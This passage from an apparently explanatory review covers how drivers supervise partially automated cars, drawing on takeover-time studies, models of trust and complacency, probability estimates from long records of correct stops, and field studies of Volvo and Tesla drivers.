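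Some of this variation depends on the traffic. In one experiment, young drivers with nothing else to do took 2.6 seconds to take over when the road was quiet and 3.5 seconds when it was busy. Two studies in the review found that getting the hands and feet ready takes about the same time in different situations, which again suggests that understanding and deciding account for much of the difference. Some drivers also take much longer than average, so a system designed for the average driver will give a fair number of people considerably less time than they need.

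None of these prompted takeover times transfers directly to a driver supervising a Level 2 system. They could be too short, because they are measured from the takeover request and leave out the time it takes to notice a silent failure. They could also be too long, because many participants were reading, watching a video or talking on the phone when the request came, while a supervising driver should already be watching the road. The 1.1 to 1.9 seconds that the Volvo's drivers had left when they steered are a better guide to partial automation, although they come from a single type of conflict.

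A system should request a take-over early when it can detect that it is reaching its limits, though in a silent failure it gives no request at all. Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza (2022), in *It's about time! Earlier take-over requests in automated driving*, found that drivers responded more safely to conflicts when the request came sooner. Liang and colleagues add that drivers may mistake a request that comes too early for a false alarm and ignore it.

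### Interrupting a car that is coping

A driver who takes over at the first sign of trouble will sometimes interrupt a car that is already avoiding the obstacle.

Britten, Johns and colleagues (2023), in *Do you trust me?*, tested this on a track in Virginia with a scene much like the Swedish one. The car was travelling at 45 mph (72 km/h) behind another vehicle when a cardboard box came into view about 78 metres ahead. This time the car avoided the box, either by braking to a stop about 9 metres short of it or by steering around it, at roughly 0.3 g (3 m/s²) in both cases. A person in the back seat again drove the car.

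Only 2 of the 34 drivers with usable video intervened, one in each type of manoeuvre. Both braked and took hold of the wheel without causing a problem. About a third of the drivers reached for the wheel during the manoeuvre, so they were prepared to act but let the car finish.

This result is only partly reassuring. The car was simulating Level 3, and the drivers knew that they did not have to watch the road and that the person behind them had a second set of controls for emergencies, which gave them good reason to stay calm. A result of 2 in 34 is also compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 20%. In a simulator study that Britten and colleagues cite, between 16% and 26% of drivers intervened when a Level 3 car braked hard for a vehicle cutting in, and some of those interventions led to collisions.

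The Swedish and Virginian experiments look nearly identical to the driver when the vehicle ahead moves aside, leaving an object in the lane three to four seconds away. Waiting for the car to respond is the right choice in the Virginian experiment, where it starts to brake or steer, but leads to a crash in the Swedish one, where it does nothing. If the driver has to choose before knowing whether the car will respond, braking in lane unnecessarily is usually safer than wrongly waiting.

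### Oversteering and unintended disengagement

Late interventions are also often rough. Lee and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers who had just resumed control from automation swerved harder than those who had been driving manually throughout. This is partly because drivers who steer late have less time and must turn more sharply. Drivers also lose the feel of the car while it steers itself, so they may turn the wheel too far and then have to correct. In simulator studies that Britten and colleagues describe, drivers who had to take over during an automated emergency lane change tended to leave the lane unsafely or hit an obstacle.

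The automation can also work against a driver who intervenes correctly. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026), 24 people overtook slower traffic on a simulated country road. In every automated trial, the car failed to detect a motorcyclist and steered onto a collision course. In one version, the driver and the automation steered at the same time, so the driver had to overpower the system. In the other, a light push on the wheel gave the driver full control, but the automation gradually took it back once the driver had eased off for more than a second. If the driver relaxed too soon, the car could steer towards the motorcyclist again.

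Participants said they felt less in control when the car resisted them or seemed to have a different goal. George and colleagues used deliberately simple systems, without the warnings that a production car might give, so their findings point to a problem to look for in real cars but don't show how common it is.

Drivers can also take control without meaning to. Some of the Tesla users Nordhoff interviewed had accidentally switched off the automation while turning the wheel slightly to prove their hands were on it. Another said that when the car jerks the wheel, a driver who is holding it will automatically disengage the system. That is useful if the jerk was an error, but a driver who has not noticed that the system is off may believe the car is still steering.

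### The accelerator

Pressing the accelerator is the right response when a car hesitates halfway across a junction. But it can easily make other errors worse, because it often leaves the automation on, and the driver may then be controlling the speed of a car that is still steering itself.

A fatal crash in Katy, Texas, on 19 June 2026 involved such an override. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a Tesla Model 3 was travelling with Full Self-Driving engaged on a residential street with a 30 mph limit when the driver overrode the system by fully pressing the accelerator. The street ended at a junction where traffic had to turn right, but the car went straight on and hit a house at more than 70 mph, killing a person inside.

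At 70 mph, a car braking at 6 metres per second squared needs about 82 metres to stop, compared with 15 metres at 30 mph. The car also could not have turned right into a residential street at close to 70 mph. Once the accelerator was down, better steering by the automation could hardly have helped.

It is still unclear why the driver pressed the pedal. He told police that he had passed out, but investigators found searches on his phone such as "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough", according to The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home*. Police arrested him for manslaughter, and he had not entered a plea by mid-July, according to ABC News' *Driver in deadly Tesla crash pressed accelerator to 100% before hitting house* (2026). The Next Web wrote that the finding clears Tesla's software in this crash, but the NTSB has not said so and is still determining the probable cause.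 Pressing the pedal was a voluntary intervention if the driver wanted the car to go faster, but not an intervention in any useful sense if he was unconscious.

### When stopping is the danger

Braking is usually the best response when a driver is unsure, but a car that stops on a motorway can be hit by other traffic. Two drivers died this way in October 2025. On 6 October, a Tesla Model 3 was stationary in the centre lane of Interstate 4 in Florida at about 9:25 pm when a lorry clipped it and pushed it into another lorry. On 31 October, just after 3 am, a pickup hit a second Model 3 that had stopped on a freeway in Mesa, Arizona.

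The link to driver assistance emerged only in August 2026, when the news site Electrek matched the crashes to reports that Tesla had filed with the regulator. Electrek's *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway* covers the Florida crash, and Lambert (2026), in *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on*, covers the Arizona crash. In both reports, Tesla stated that a driver-assistance system was verified to be engaged and that the car's speed was zero. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, notes that Tesla blacked out its account of what happened and the software version.

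These filings do not establish that the automation stopped the cars, because manufacturers have to report a crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact (TechRadar, *Tesla Autopilot and FSD face fresh scrutiny after two fatal freeway crashes*). The system may have braked for something that wasn't there or stopped because the driver had become unresponsive, or the driver may have braked. Florida troopers could not explain why the first car had stopped in the road, and no public information shows why either car stopped.

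If the automation did brake for no reason, an alert driver would normally have had time to overrule it. Slowing from 65 mph (29 metres per second) to a standstill at 3 metres per second squared takes nearly ten seconds. During that time, a driver who sees an empty road ahead and traffic behind can press the accelerator. But it is hard to be sure that the road is empty, especially at night. A driver who has learned that the car sometimes detects things first may let it slow in case it has done so again, and that hesitation is reasonable for a second or two.

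Once the car has stopped, how long the driver has to respond depends on the traffic behind. Suppose a lorry is approaching in the same lane at 65 mph and its driver does not brake. If the stopped car pulls away at 3 metres per second squared, the lorry gains 29² / (2 × 3), or about 140 metres, before the car matches its speed. The lorry covers another 44 metres in the 1.5 seconds the car's driver takes to react. To avoid being hit, the driver therefore has to start responding when the lorry is still about 185 metres back, a little over six seconds away, and visible only in the mirror.

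## How trust grows with a faultless record

Drivers on the Swedish test track had watched the Volvo drive without a mistake for only half an hour when the obstacle appeared, yet nearly two-thirds of those who rated their trust had high trust that the car would cope. Owners may watch the same feature succeed for months. A driver who sees a car do well should expect it to do well again, so some growth in trust is reasonable. But trust can become dangerous if it grows faster than the record justifies and the driver watches less as a result.

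### What 999 correct stops show

Koopman gives the example of a car whose maker advertises that it stops at stop signs. If it stops at only half of them, the driver will be ready to brake at every sign or will give up on the feature. But Koopman doubts that any driver whose car has stopped at 999 signs in a row will be ready to brake when it drives through the thousandth.

It is possible to work out what those 999 stops tell the driver. Suppose the driver began with no opinion at all, so that every failure rate from 0 to 100% seemed equally likely. A car with failure rate *f* makes *n* correct stops in a row with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ, so each stop makes the high failure rates less believable. Averaging over the rates that remain gives the chance of a failure at the next sign:

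1 / (*n* + 2).

After 999 correct stops, the estimated chance that the car fails at the next sign is 1 in 1,001. But its true failure rate may be higher, and the driver may just have been lucky so far. The driver can be 95% sure that the rate is no higher than 1 − 0.05^(1/(*n* + 1)), where *n* is the number of correct stops. This limit is roughly 3/*n* for long records, or about 3 in 1,000 after 999 stops. A car with that failure rate would still get through 999 signs without a failure about one time in twenty.

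| Correct stops in a row | Chance of failure at the next sign | 95% upper bound | Time needed at ten signs a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 in 22 | 1 in 8 | 2 days |
| 100 | 1 in 102 | 1 in 34 | 10 days |
| 999 | 1 in 1,001 | 1 in 334 | 100 days |
| 30,000 | 1 in 30,002 | 1 in 10,000 | 8 years |

With the costs assumed earlier, intervening makes sense once the chance of an accident exceeds about 1 in 10,000. The upper bound falls below that figure only after about 30,000 correct stops. This comparison slightly overstates the risk, because running a stop sign at an empty junction hurts nobody. It also doesn't mean that the driver should brake at every sign, since far from the junction the driver still has time to see whether the car slows down.

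### Why one driver's record is too short

A record of 999 correct stops in a row hardly distinguishes a safe car from an unsafe one. About 90% of drivers will see such a record if their car fails at 1 stop sign in 10,000, and 37% will if it fails at 1 in 1,000. The record therefore raises the odds that a driver has the better car by a factor of only about two and a half, although the worse car fails ten times as often.

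A manufacturer's fleet of 100,000 cars, each passing ten stop signs a day, makes 30,000 stops in about 45 minutes. If the company detects and counts the failures, it can learn within a day how often the system fails, which an owner can't learn in a decade.

The calculation also assumes that every stop is an independent test. Most people drive the same roads repeatedly, so 999 stops may be about 200 stops at each of five signs. That is good evidence about those five signs. For a sign on a new road, half hidden by a tree, the driver has closer to five observations than 999, and with five the same formula gives a 1 in 7 chance of failure. The right estimate lies between this and the one based on 999 stops, because the car uses the same software for every sign.

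A software update weakens the record in a similar way. Most updates probably don't make a feature worse, but the driver can't tell which ones do. If the driver counts each stop under the old version as a tenth of a stop under the new one, the estimate rises from 1 in 1,001 back to about 1 in 102.

Few people start with no opinion, and what they assume at the start can matter more than the record. Suppose a new owner thinks there is a 50% chance that the feature will never fail, and has no idea how often it fails otherwise. After 999 correct stops, this owner is 99.9% sure that the feature never fails and puts the chance of failure at the next sign at about 1 in a million. That is a thousand times lower than the estimate of a driver who saw the same stops but started with no opinion, and the difference comes from an assumption that 999 stops could not have tested.

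Experienced workers make the same kind of inference. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance on the use of that word in accident reports, describes a near miss on a railway near Doncaster in May 2015. A team of track workers had walked back from their site without incident while trains were running, and after lunch they assumed they could do it again.

### Three accounts of trust

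Early experiments on trust in automation used simulated factories. Muir and Moray (1996) had people run a milk pasteurisation plant with a pump they could leave on automatic or control by hand. Trust depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed, and any sign of incompetence reduced trust, even an error that did not affect the plant's output. People used the automation when they trusted it and otherwise took over. They also watched it less when they trusted it more, which is the finding most relevant to a supervising driver.

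Lee and Moray, who used a similar plant, also considered the operator's confidence in their own ability. In their account, people tend to choose automatic control when they trust the automation more than their own ability to do the job by hand, and manual control otherwise. This explains why two drivers who trust a car equally may use it differently. A driver who hates motorway merges may leave the automation on despite serious doubts about it, while one who enjoys them takes over. It also suggests that a driver who rarely drives by hand and becomes less sure of their own skill may rely on the car more, even though it has not improved.

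Lee and See (2004) made calibration, the match between trust and the automation's real capability, the central issue. In *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) give Lee and See's definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Trusting a system too much leads to misuse, such as reading while the car steers, and trusting it too little leads to disuse.

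Lee and See distinguish three bases for trust. A driver may consider performance (the car has stopped at every sign), process (it finds signs with cameras, which fog can blind) or purpose (the company built it for motorways). Drivers mostly learn about performance from ordinary use, but they would need to understand the process to realise that 999 stops in clear weather are little evidence of how the car will perform in fog.

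They also use the term "resolution" for how precisely trust reflects differences in capability. If a car stops at 99.99% of red lights but only 99% of stop signs, a driver with good resolution watches much more closely at stop signs. A driver who trusts the car at about 99.5% everywhere is roughly right on average, but trusts it too little at red lights and too much at stop signs.

This last account is the most useful for judging supervision, because it makes high trust a problem only when it exceeds the car's reliability. It is also the hardest to apply, since it requires knowing how often the car fails. Kohn and colleagues add that researchers often measure trust with questionnaires given once or twice, which can't capture how it changes over time.

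### How fast trust rises, falls and recovers

Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues (2021), in *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving*, tracked how trust changed from one event to the next. They showed 42 students short videos of a simulated Level 3 car approaching hazards such as a broken-down lorry. Half of the students first watched ten videos in which the car handled every hazard, and the others watched ten in which it failed every time. All then watched 20 more, in which the car failed one, four or six times, depending on the session. Each video paused before the outcome so the student could say whether they would take over.

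The students' trust ratings soon matched the car's accuracy in the later videos, however the first ten had gone. But the first ten videos still affected their decisions about taking over. Students who had started with successes made decisions that more often matched what the car could handle. Part of that difference comes from the measure itself, because when a car fails in only one video out of 20, a person who never takes over makes the right decision in the other 19. Still, the result suggests that drivers can honestly report that they have adjusted their trust while a first impression continues to affect what they do. The size of the effect in a real car is unknown, because the students were only watching videos and could not get hurt.

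Ayoub and colleagues also review experiments with Level 3 simulators. Hergeth and colleagues found that the first takeover request sharply reduced trust, but that trust then rose from the first request to the eighth. Drivers seem to have learned that they could handle the requests. Schwarz and colleagues found that people whose first drive had no takeover requests did not lose trust when their second drive had some. An early faultless period may thus protect trust against later evidence. However, a takeover request is a mild failure, since the system detects its own limit. A failure without warning that nearly causes a crash could affect trust much more.

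Trying a partially automated car on real roads can raise or lower a driver's trust in it. Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues (2023), in *Do driver's characteristics, system performance, perceived safety, and trust influence how drivers...*, cite one study in which drivers trusted the car less afterwards, and another in which trust rose and drivers spent more time on other activities and less on watching the road. These opposite results would make sense if drivers start with different expectations and then learn from what the car does.

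Lee and Moray found that operators' trust in a simulated plant had some inertia. It depended on how much they had trusted the system shortly before, as well as on current performance and faults, so it recovered gradually after a fault. To see how such inertia could affect a supervising driver, suppose that after each stop sign the driver's expectation of failure moves 5% of the way towards what just happened. If it starts at 50%, *n* correct stops reduce it to 0.5 × 0.95ⁿ. It falls below 1 in 10,000 after 167 correct stops, or 17 days at ten signs a day, but the driver would need 30,000 correct stops to be sure that failures are that rare.

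If the car then runs a stop sign, the driver's expectation of failure jumps to 5%, and the driver will be very alert at the next sign. Expectation halves after 14 correct stops and falls below 1 in 10,000 again after 122, which takes less than two weeks. A driver who gave every stop equal weight would react less at first, raising the estimate to only 1 in 501, but would still put it at about 1 in 560 after those 122 stops. Giving recent events extra weight makes sense when the software keeps changing, but it also makes the driver forget rare failures long before the next one is due. The 5% is only an assumption, and people probably remember a frightening failure for longer than this rule implies.

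Liu, Hiraoka and Tanaka (2019), in *Explicit behaviors affected by driver's trust in a driving automation system*, tested how a faultless record affects drivers' braking. Participants used adaptive cruise control at up to 100 km/h in a simulator and reported their trust continuously with two paddles on the steering wheel, pressing neither for complete trust, one for moderate trust and both for complete distrust. In the first two drives, each about 20 minutes long, the system handled every car that cut in. At the end of the third drive, a large trailer ahead swerved around a stopped vehicle that the system could not handle.

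Five of the ten drivers with usable data crashed, including one who never braked before the collision. Among the other nine, those who trusted the system more during the event tended to brake later (*r* = 0.75). Drivers also tended to rest their foot further from the pedals when they trusted the system completely. Two drivers had shown complete trust less than 10% of the time, and both braked in time. The other eight had shown it more than 84% of the time.

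With so few people, the correlation is only suggestive, and it is unclear what caused what. Liu and colleagues measured trust during the emergency. A driver who noticed early that the trailer was slowing would have pressed the paddles and braked sooner, so noticing could have caused both. Foot position is easier to interpret because a foot farther from the brake takes longer to reach it, whatever the reason it was there.

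### Whether trust spreads from one capability to another

Koopman expects drivers to learn a car's abilities one at a time. For example, they may relax at red lights once the car has handled 20, 50 or 100 of them, but stay ready where an exit splits from the motorway. When an ability they have come to rely on fails, they respond more slowly and less accurately, and Koopman thinks bold warnings in the manual do little to change this.

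Muir and Moray found that when one function of an automatic pump was unreliable, people also came to distrust another function of the same pump, but not an independent component of the same plant. How far distrust spreads in a car may therefore depend on which functions the driver regards as separate. Someone who thinks of lane centring and cruise control as two products might lose confidence only in the one that made the error. With a system such as Full Self-Driving, which has one name and one switch, a bad turn could make the driver doubt its braking too.

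The cause of an error also seems to matter. In an experiment summarised by Ayoub and colleagues, Luo and colleagues found that trust fell significantly when the car's own sensors were at fault, compared with problems outside the car such as a roadblock. Similarly, the Porsche drivers were more tolerant of situations that their system was not designed to handle.

These experiments provide more evidence about how distrust spreads than about how trust does, though the spread of trust matters more for safety. Many of the Tesla users whom Nordhoff and De Winter interviewed became more careful on roads where they had not tried the system, which suggests that their trust did not carry over completely. But drivers can trust one capability and not another only if they can tell the two apart. Koopman imagines a car that recognises traffic lights stacked vertically but not horizontally. Most drivers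 don't distinguish between the two kinds, so a hundred successes with one will raise their trust in how the car handles the other. Koopman considers a car that stops at most lights arguably more dangerous than one that isn't designed to stop at any, because the driver of the second car knows they must stop it themselves.

### An experiment on constant and varying reliability

In the laboratory, researchers can make automation fail often enough to measure how many failures people catch. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the best-known experiments of this kind, with 40 people. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), from the same laboratory, details the comparison between constant and varying reliability, which involved 24 adults aged 19 to 43.

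Each participant worked at a simulated cockpit for four 30-minute sessions. They used a joystick to keep a target centred and managed the fuel in several tanks, both by hand, while a computer monitored four gauges and corrected any pointer that drifted off centre. Sixteen of these faults occurred every ten minutes. When the computer missed one, the participant had ten seconds to notice it and press a key. The researchers told all participants that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to catch the faults it missed.

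For half of the participants, the automation caught the same number of faults in every ten-minute block, either 14 of 16 (87.5%) or 9 of 16 (56.25%). For the others, it alternated between these two levels of reliability from block to block.

The two groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes. In each of the next eleven blocks, people whose automation varied in reliability caught significantly more of the faults it missed. After the fourth block they caught more than 80%, while detection in the constant-reliability group stayed low. The 1993 paper also reports substantially worse detection under constant reliability after about 20 minutes. In the last 20 minutes of the 1992 experiment, the automation stopped working altogether, and the constant-reliability group then improved but did not catch up.

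Parasuraman and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations. The two groups had done equally well when they monitored the gauges by hand, they responded equally fast to the faults they noticed, and they performed about equally on the other two tasks. The researchers favour an explanation from the psychologist Ellen Langer, who described how people form a fixed view of something when they first meet it and stop questioning that view if the thing keeps behaving the same way. Automation that alternates between high and low reliability prevents people from forming a fixed view. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) reproduces the difference between constant and varying reliability in a simple computer model of learning, so the difference can be explained without assuming a lapse of duty or character.

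Among people with constant reliability, those whose automation caught 87.5% of the faults monitored it no worse than those whose automation caught 56.25%, although the subgroups were too small to exclude a moderate difference. The experiment therefore does not show that better automation produces worse monitoring. In this range, constant reliability made monitoring worse. Both levels are also very poor by the standards of a car. The better automation failed twice every ten minutes, while car owners may go months without a serious failure.

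How far the result applies to drivers also depends on what else they are doing. Parasuraman and colleagues found that when monitoring was the only task, people caught failures very efficiently, whether or not reliability varied. A driver who only watches the road might therefore escape the effect, while one who is also choosing music or reading messages is in the same position as the cockpit participants. However, the drivers on the Swedish track had no second task, and more than a quarter still hit the obstacle.

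### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge wrote about process plants. Her central irony is that the more advanced the automation is, the more crucial the human contribution may be. Designers regard operators as unreliable and try to remove them, but still leave them the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate, which tend to be the hard ones. In a car, the automation can drive on an empty motorway, but the driver has to step in when it misreads the road.

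The driver also gets less practice for that moment. Physical skills fade without use, especially the sense of how strongly to act and when. Bainbridge observed that an experienced plant operator makes few, smooth adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. After long periods of monitoring, an experienced operator can become like an inexperienced one. Yet something is usually wrong when a person has to take over, so they need more skill than usual. Bainbridge also worried that the plants of the time relied on operators who had learned the job by hand, and that the next generation would not have that experience. The same could happen to people who learn to drive with automation on.

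Bainbridge, citing Mackworth's 1950 experiments, argued that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens. A road offers much more to see than a dial, but a supervising driver is watching for the car's mistakes, and hours of traffic may pass without one.

Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a tyre slowly loses pressure and the car pulls to one side, lane centring can steer against the pull so that the driver feels nothing until the system reaches its limit. Someone steering by hand would have felt the pull much earlier. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to make their failures obvious.

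Despite these ironies, improving a car does not always make it more dangerous. A failure does harm only if the driver misses it, so the risk of harm depends on the car's failure rate multiplied by the share of failures that the driver misses. The invented figures below show how the two can interact.

| Signs at which the car fails to stop | Failures the driver misses | Signs run per million |
|---|---|---|
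| 1 in 2 | 1 in 1,000 | 500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 in 10 | 800 |
| 1 in 100,000 | All | 10 |

The second car is 500 times as reliable as the first but runs more stop signs, because its driver has nearly stopped checking. The third is safer than either, even without any help from its driver. Once the driver catches no errors, supervision can't get any worse, so further improvements to the car only make it safer. The risk is highest at intermediate reliability, where the driver pays little attention but the car still makes errors that the driver needs to catch.

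Making the automation fail more often does not solve the problem because, as Bainbridge warned, people would then stop trusting it. She concluded that the most successful systems, which seldom need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training that person.

*The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that safety specialists tend to treat variation in how people perform as a weakness to remove, although few of their own remedies would work without it. This is a fair point about supervising drivers, because a rule such as "brake when in doubt" depends on the driver noticing when a lorry is close behind.

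### Whether complacency is an error

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that a driver who watches less is not necessarily doing something wrong. A person with several things to watch has to divide their attention, and there is a best rate for checking each one. Someone who checks at that rate will still miss failures that come and go between looks. So neither a missed failure nor a drop in checking proves complacency. To prove it, researchers have to show that the person checked less often than they should have. Moray and Inagaki also objected to the blame that the word "complacency" implies, writing in a passage quoted by Aerossurance that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

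In the cockpit experiment, a missed fault stayed on the gauge for ten seconds. A person who looked at the gauges every 30 seconds would catch only a third of these faults, but checking that often might be sensible for someone with two other tasks to do. The experiment measured how many faults people caught but not where they looked, so it could not show whether they checked the gauges too seldom.

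A small model shows what the best rate depends on. Let a failure occur on average λ times per second and cost *M* if the person misses it, let *w* be the number of seconds in which they can still correct it, and let each look cost *g*. A person who looks every *T* seconds, with *T* longer than *w*, catches a share *w*/*T* of the failures. Looking costs *g*/*T* per second and missed failures cost λ*M*(1 − *w*/*T*), which add up to

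λ*M* + (*g* − λ*Mw*) / *T*.

If a look costs less than λ*Mw*, waiting longer between looks always gives a worse result, and the best policy is to look every *w* seconds. If it costs more, the best policy is not to look at all. In this model, reliability determines whether checking is worthwhile but doesn't affect how often to check.

Bagheri and Jamieson built a more detailed model of the cockpit task in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*. They also found that the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. When they applied the model to earlier data, people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than they could have. But they became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less so.

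Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey answered in 2010 with *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of the evidence. They accept that complacency means watching less than some standard requires, and add that it should have a visible effect, such as detecting a problem late or not at all. They attribute it to people shifting their attention from the automated task to manual tasks that compete with it. They note that complacency occurs in experts as well as beginners and that simple practice does not overcome it. If people were merely slow to find the best rate of checking, practice should help.

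Moray and Inagaki are right that without a standard, "complacent" just means that someone missed something. Their objection has less force for cars, because the standard for drivers is usually demanding but easy to meet. In the motorway scene, the driver had to brake within about 4.3 seconds of the first sign of trouble. Allowing 1.5 seconds to react leaves a *w* of 2.8 seconds. If such a failure occurs once in 1,000 hours, and the crash is 10,000 times as bad as a needless intervention, then λ*Mw* is about 0.008. Looking at the road every 2.8 seconds is therefore worthwhile as long as a look is less than about 1/130 as bad as a needless intervention, and a look is almost no burden for a driver with nothing else to do. By this standard, the Uber driver's 26.5-second glance away from the road was far too long.

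As failures become rarer, watching the car eventually stops being worthwhile. At one failure in 10 million hours, a look would be worthwhile only if it were less than about a millionth as burdensome as a needless intervention, so a driver who stopped watching might be acting reasonably. Partial automation is supposed to be well short of that reliability, which is why it has a supervising driver.

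Parasuraman and Manzey's account explains how drivers can crash while watching the road, which a rate of checking cannot explain. Nearly all the drivers who crashed on the Swedish track were looking ahead, so counting their glances in the last seconds would not have revealed a problem. They saw the obstacle but left the car to deal with it. A standard for drivers therefore has to cover how they respond to what they see, as well as how often they look.

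Drivers can't apply either side's standard to themselves, because they don't know λ, the car's real failure rate. An owner whose car has stopped correctly at 999 stop signs may estimate the risk sensibly from that record, watch accordingly, and still watch too little. Gemma Innes-Jones, in a 2012 paper discussed by Aerossurance, suggests asking whether a person failed to perceive a risk or perceived it and accepted it. A driver who streams television at the wheel has probably accepted a risk, while the owner at the thousandth stop sign more likely hasn't perceived one. The company is much better placed to know about that risk, because it can count failures across its whole fleet.

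## How complacency shows over weeks and months of use

Researchers study whether drivers watch less as they get used to a car by fitting it with cameras and recording the driver for weeks. The recordings show where the driver looks, what their hands are doing and whether the automation is on. From these, researchers can tell whether drivers do other things more when the automation is on, and whether that changes with time. The recordings don't show how often the car would fail, so they can't prove complacency in the strict sense.

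### Volvo drivers over four weeks

The best-known figures come from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, and MIT's AgeLab. Ten volunteers borrowed a Volvo S90 for four weeks. Its Pilot Assist system steers and controls speed but requires hands on the wheel. In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) looked for drivers handling electronics or taking both hands off the wheel. They call both behaviours "disengagement", meaning disengagement from driving, not the automation switching off.

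IIHS recoded all the video after finding errors in its first results. According to the correction at the top of IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), the ten drivers were more than 3 times as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month with Pilot Assist as at the beginning, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. The figure of 17 probably compares Pilot Assist with manual driving, because in a later analysis of the same ten people, the odds of hands-free driving with Pilot Assist in the last two weeks were 17.4 times those in manual driving and 9.6 times those with Pilot Assist in the first two weeks.

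These ratios are large partly because hands-free driving was rare at first. It took up 0.5% of the time with Pilot Assist in the first half of the trial and 6.2% in the second. The 6.2% comes from a total of about one hour of Pilot Assist driving by all ten people, so it amounts to less than four minutes with no hands on the wheel. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of 17.4 runs from 3.4 to 88.

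In *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) added two more groups, for a total of 29 drivers. The table shows the share of motorway time the drivers spent on visual-manual activities, such as using a phone, eating, grooming or operating the car's controls.

| Group | By hand, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | By hand, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
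|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% |

Groups A and B began cautiously, doing fewer other activities with Pilot Assist than when driving by hand. By the second half of the month, they were doing more with it than by hand. Group B kept their hands on the wheel almost all the time but ate and groomed far more. Group C had no cautious phase and spent about a third of the time on other activities from the start.

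Some of the change in the first two groups might come from getting used to a borrowed car and its cameras, which would affect manual driving too. In group A, the odds of visual-manual activity rose by a factor of 3.3 with Pilot Assist and 1.4 in manual driving, so the factor was about 2.4 times as large with Pilot Assist. In group B it was about 5 times as large, but that comparison is based on just over 30 minutes of Pilot Assist driving in the second half.

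Group C is harder to interpret because several things changed at once. Volvo had updated the lane centring and the warnings by then. The researchers had also started recruiting people who drove more on motorways, and they emphasised the system's benefits more in training. Reagan and colleagues can't separate these influences. But group C accounts for about 26 of the roughly 31 hours of Pilot Assist driving in the data, and people who use such a system a lot matter most for safety.

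### Learning the timing of the reminders

Autopilot in the 2020 Tesla Model 3 checked drivers' attention by detecting slight turns of the wheel. If it detected none, it displayed a silent reminder, then added tones, and finally slowed the car and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. For *Finding windows of opportunity* (2025), Mueller, Gershon and colleagues lent these cars for a month to 14 people who had never used partial automation. Over 12,161 miles with Autopilot on, the drivers triggered 3,858 alerts, or about one every three miles. They responded to 98% of them before the first tone.

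| Week | Silent reminders per 1,000 miles | Escalated alerts per 1,000 miles | Lockouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 | 1 |

The video suggests that drivers became less attentive, although the escalated alerts alone would suggest the opposite. From ten seconds before the silent reminders to ten seconds after, the share of time drivers had no hands on the wheel was 33 percentage points higher in week four than in week one. Their share of time on activities unrelated to driving rose by 9 points, as did glances away from both the road and the car's display. When drivers let go of the wheel after an alert, they also did so about a second sooner than in the first week.

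Mueller and colleagues conclude that drivers learned how long they could do something else before the alerts escalated. They also see a benefit, because the reminders taught drivers to keep each lapse short. IIHS president David Harkey was more critical in the institute's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), saying that people trained to think that attention means nudging the wheel will nudge the wheel.

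The number of alerts is a poor measure of inattention by itself. In about half of the silent reminders, the driver had a hand on the wheel but wasn't turning it enough for the sensor to detect. Sunglasses and darkness also made it impossible to code glances in about a third of the reminders. One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, so the fall in lockouts is weak evidence about the other 13 people. That driver tried to switch Autopilot back on after three of the lockouts, once within two seconds.

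### Where Tesla drivers look

Two other MIT studies focus on drivers' glances. In *Visual attention and steering wheel control*, researchers recorded 16 Tesla owners on free-flowing motorways. As soon as the owners switched Autopilot on, they looked down and at the centre screen more, and hands-free driving rose by 32%. Boredom on that trip can't explain a change that happened within seconds. The owners had probably formed these habits long before and returned to them each time they switched Autopilot on.

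*A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* analyses 290 occasions when drivers switched Autopilot off in non-critical situations. Glances away from the road lasted longer with Autopilot on. The most common and longest were glances down or at the centre screen that were unrelated to driving, and 22% of these lasted more than two seconds. Drivers also made fewer driving-related glances off the road, such as mirror checks. Glances at the road hardly changed in length, so measuring only those would not have revealed the difference.

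At 65 mph, a car travels 58 metres in two seconds. Most glances in the study were shorter than the 2.8 seconds a driver can spare in the motorway scene, but a driver who makes hundreds of them on a journey will sometimes look away at a bad moment.

### Owners, borrowers and a control day

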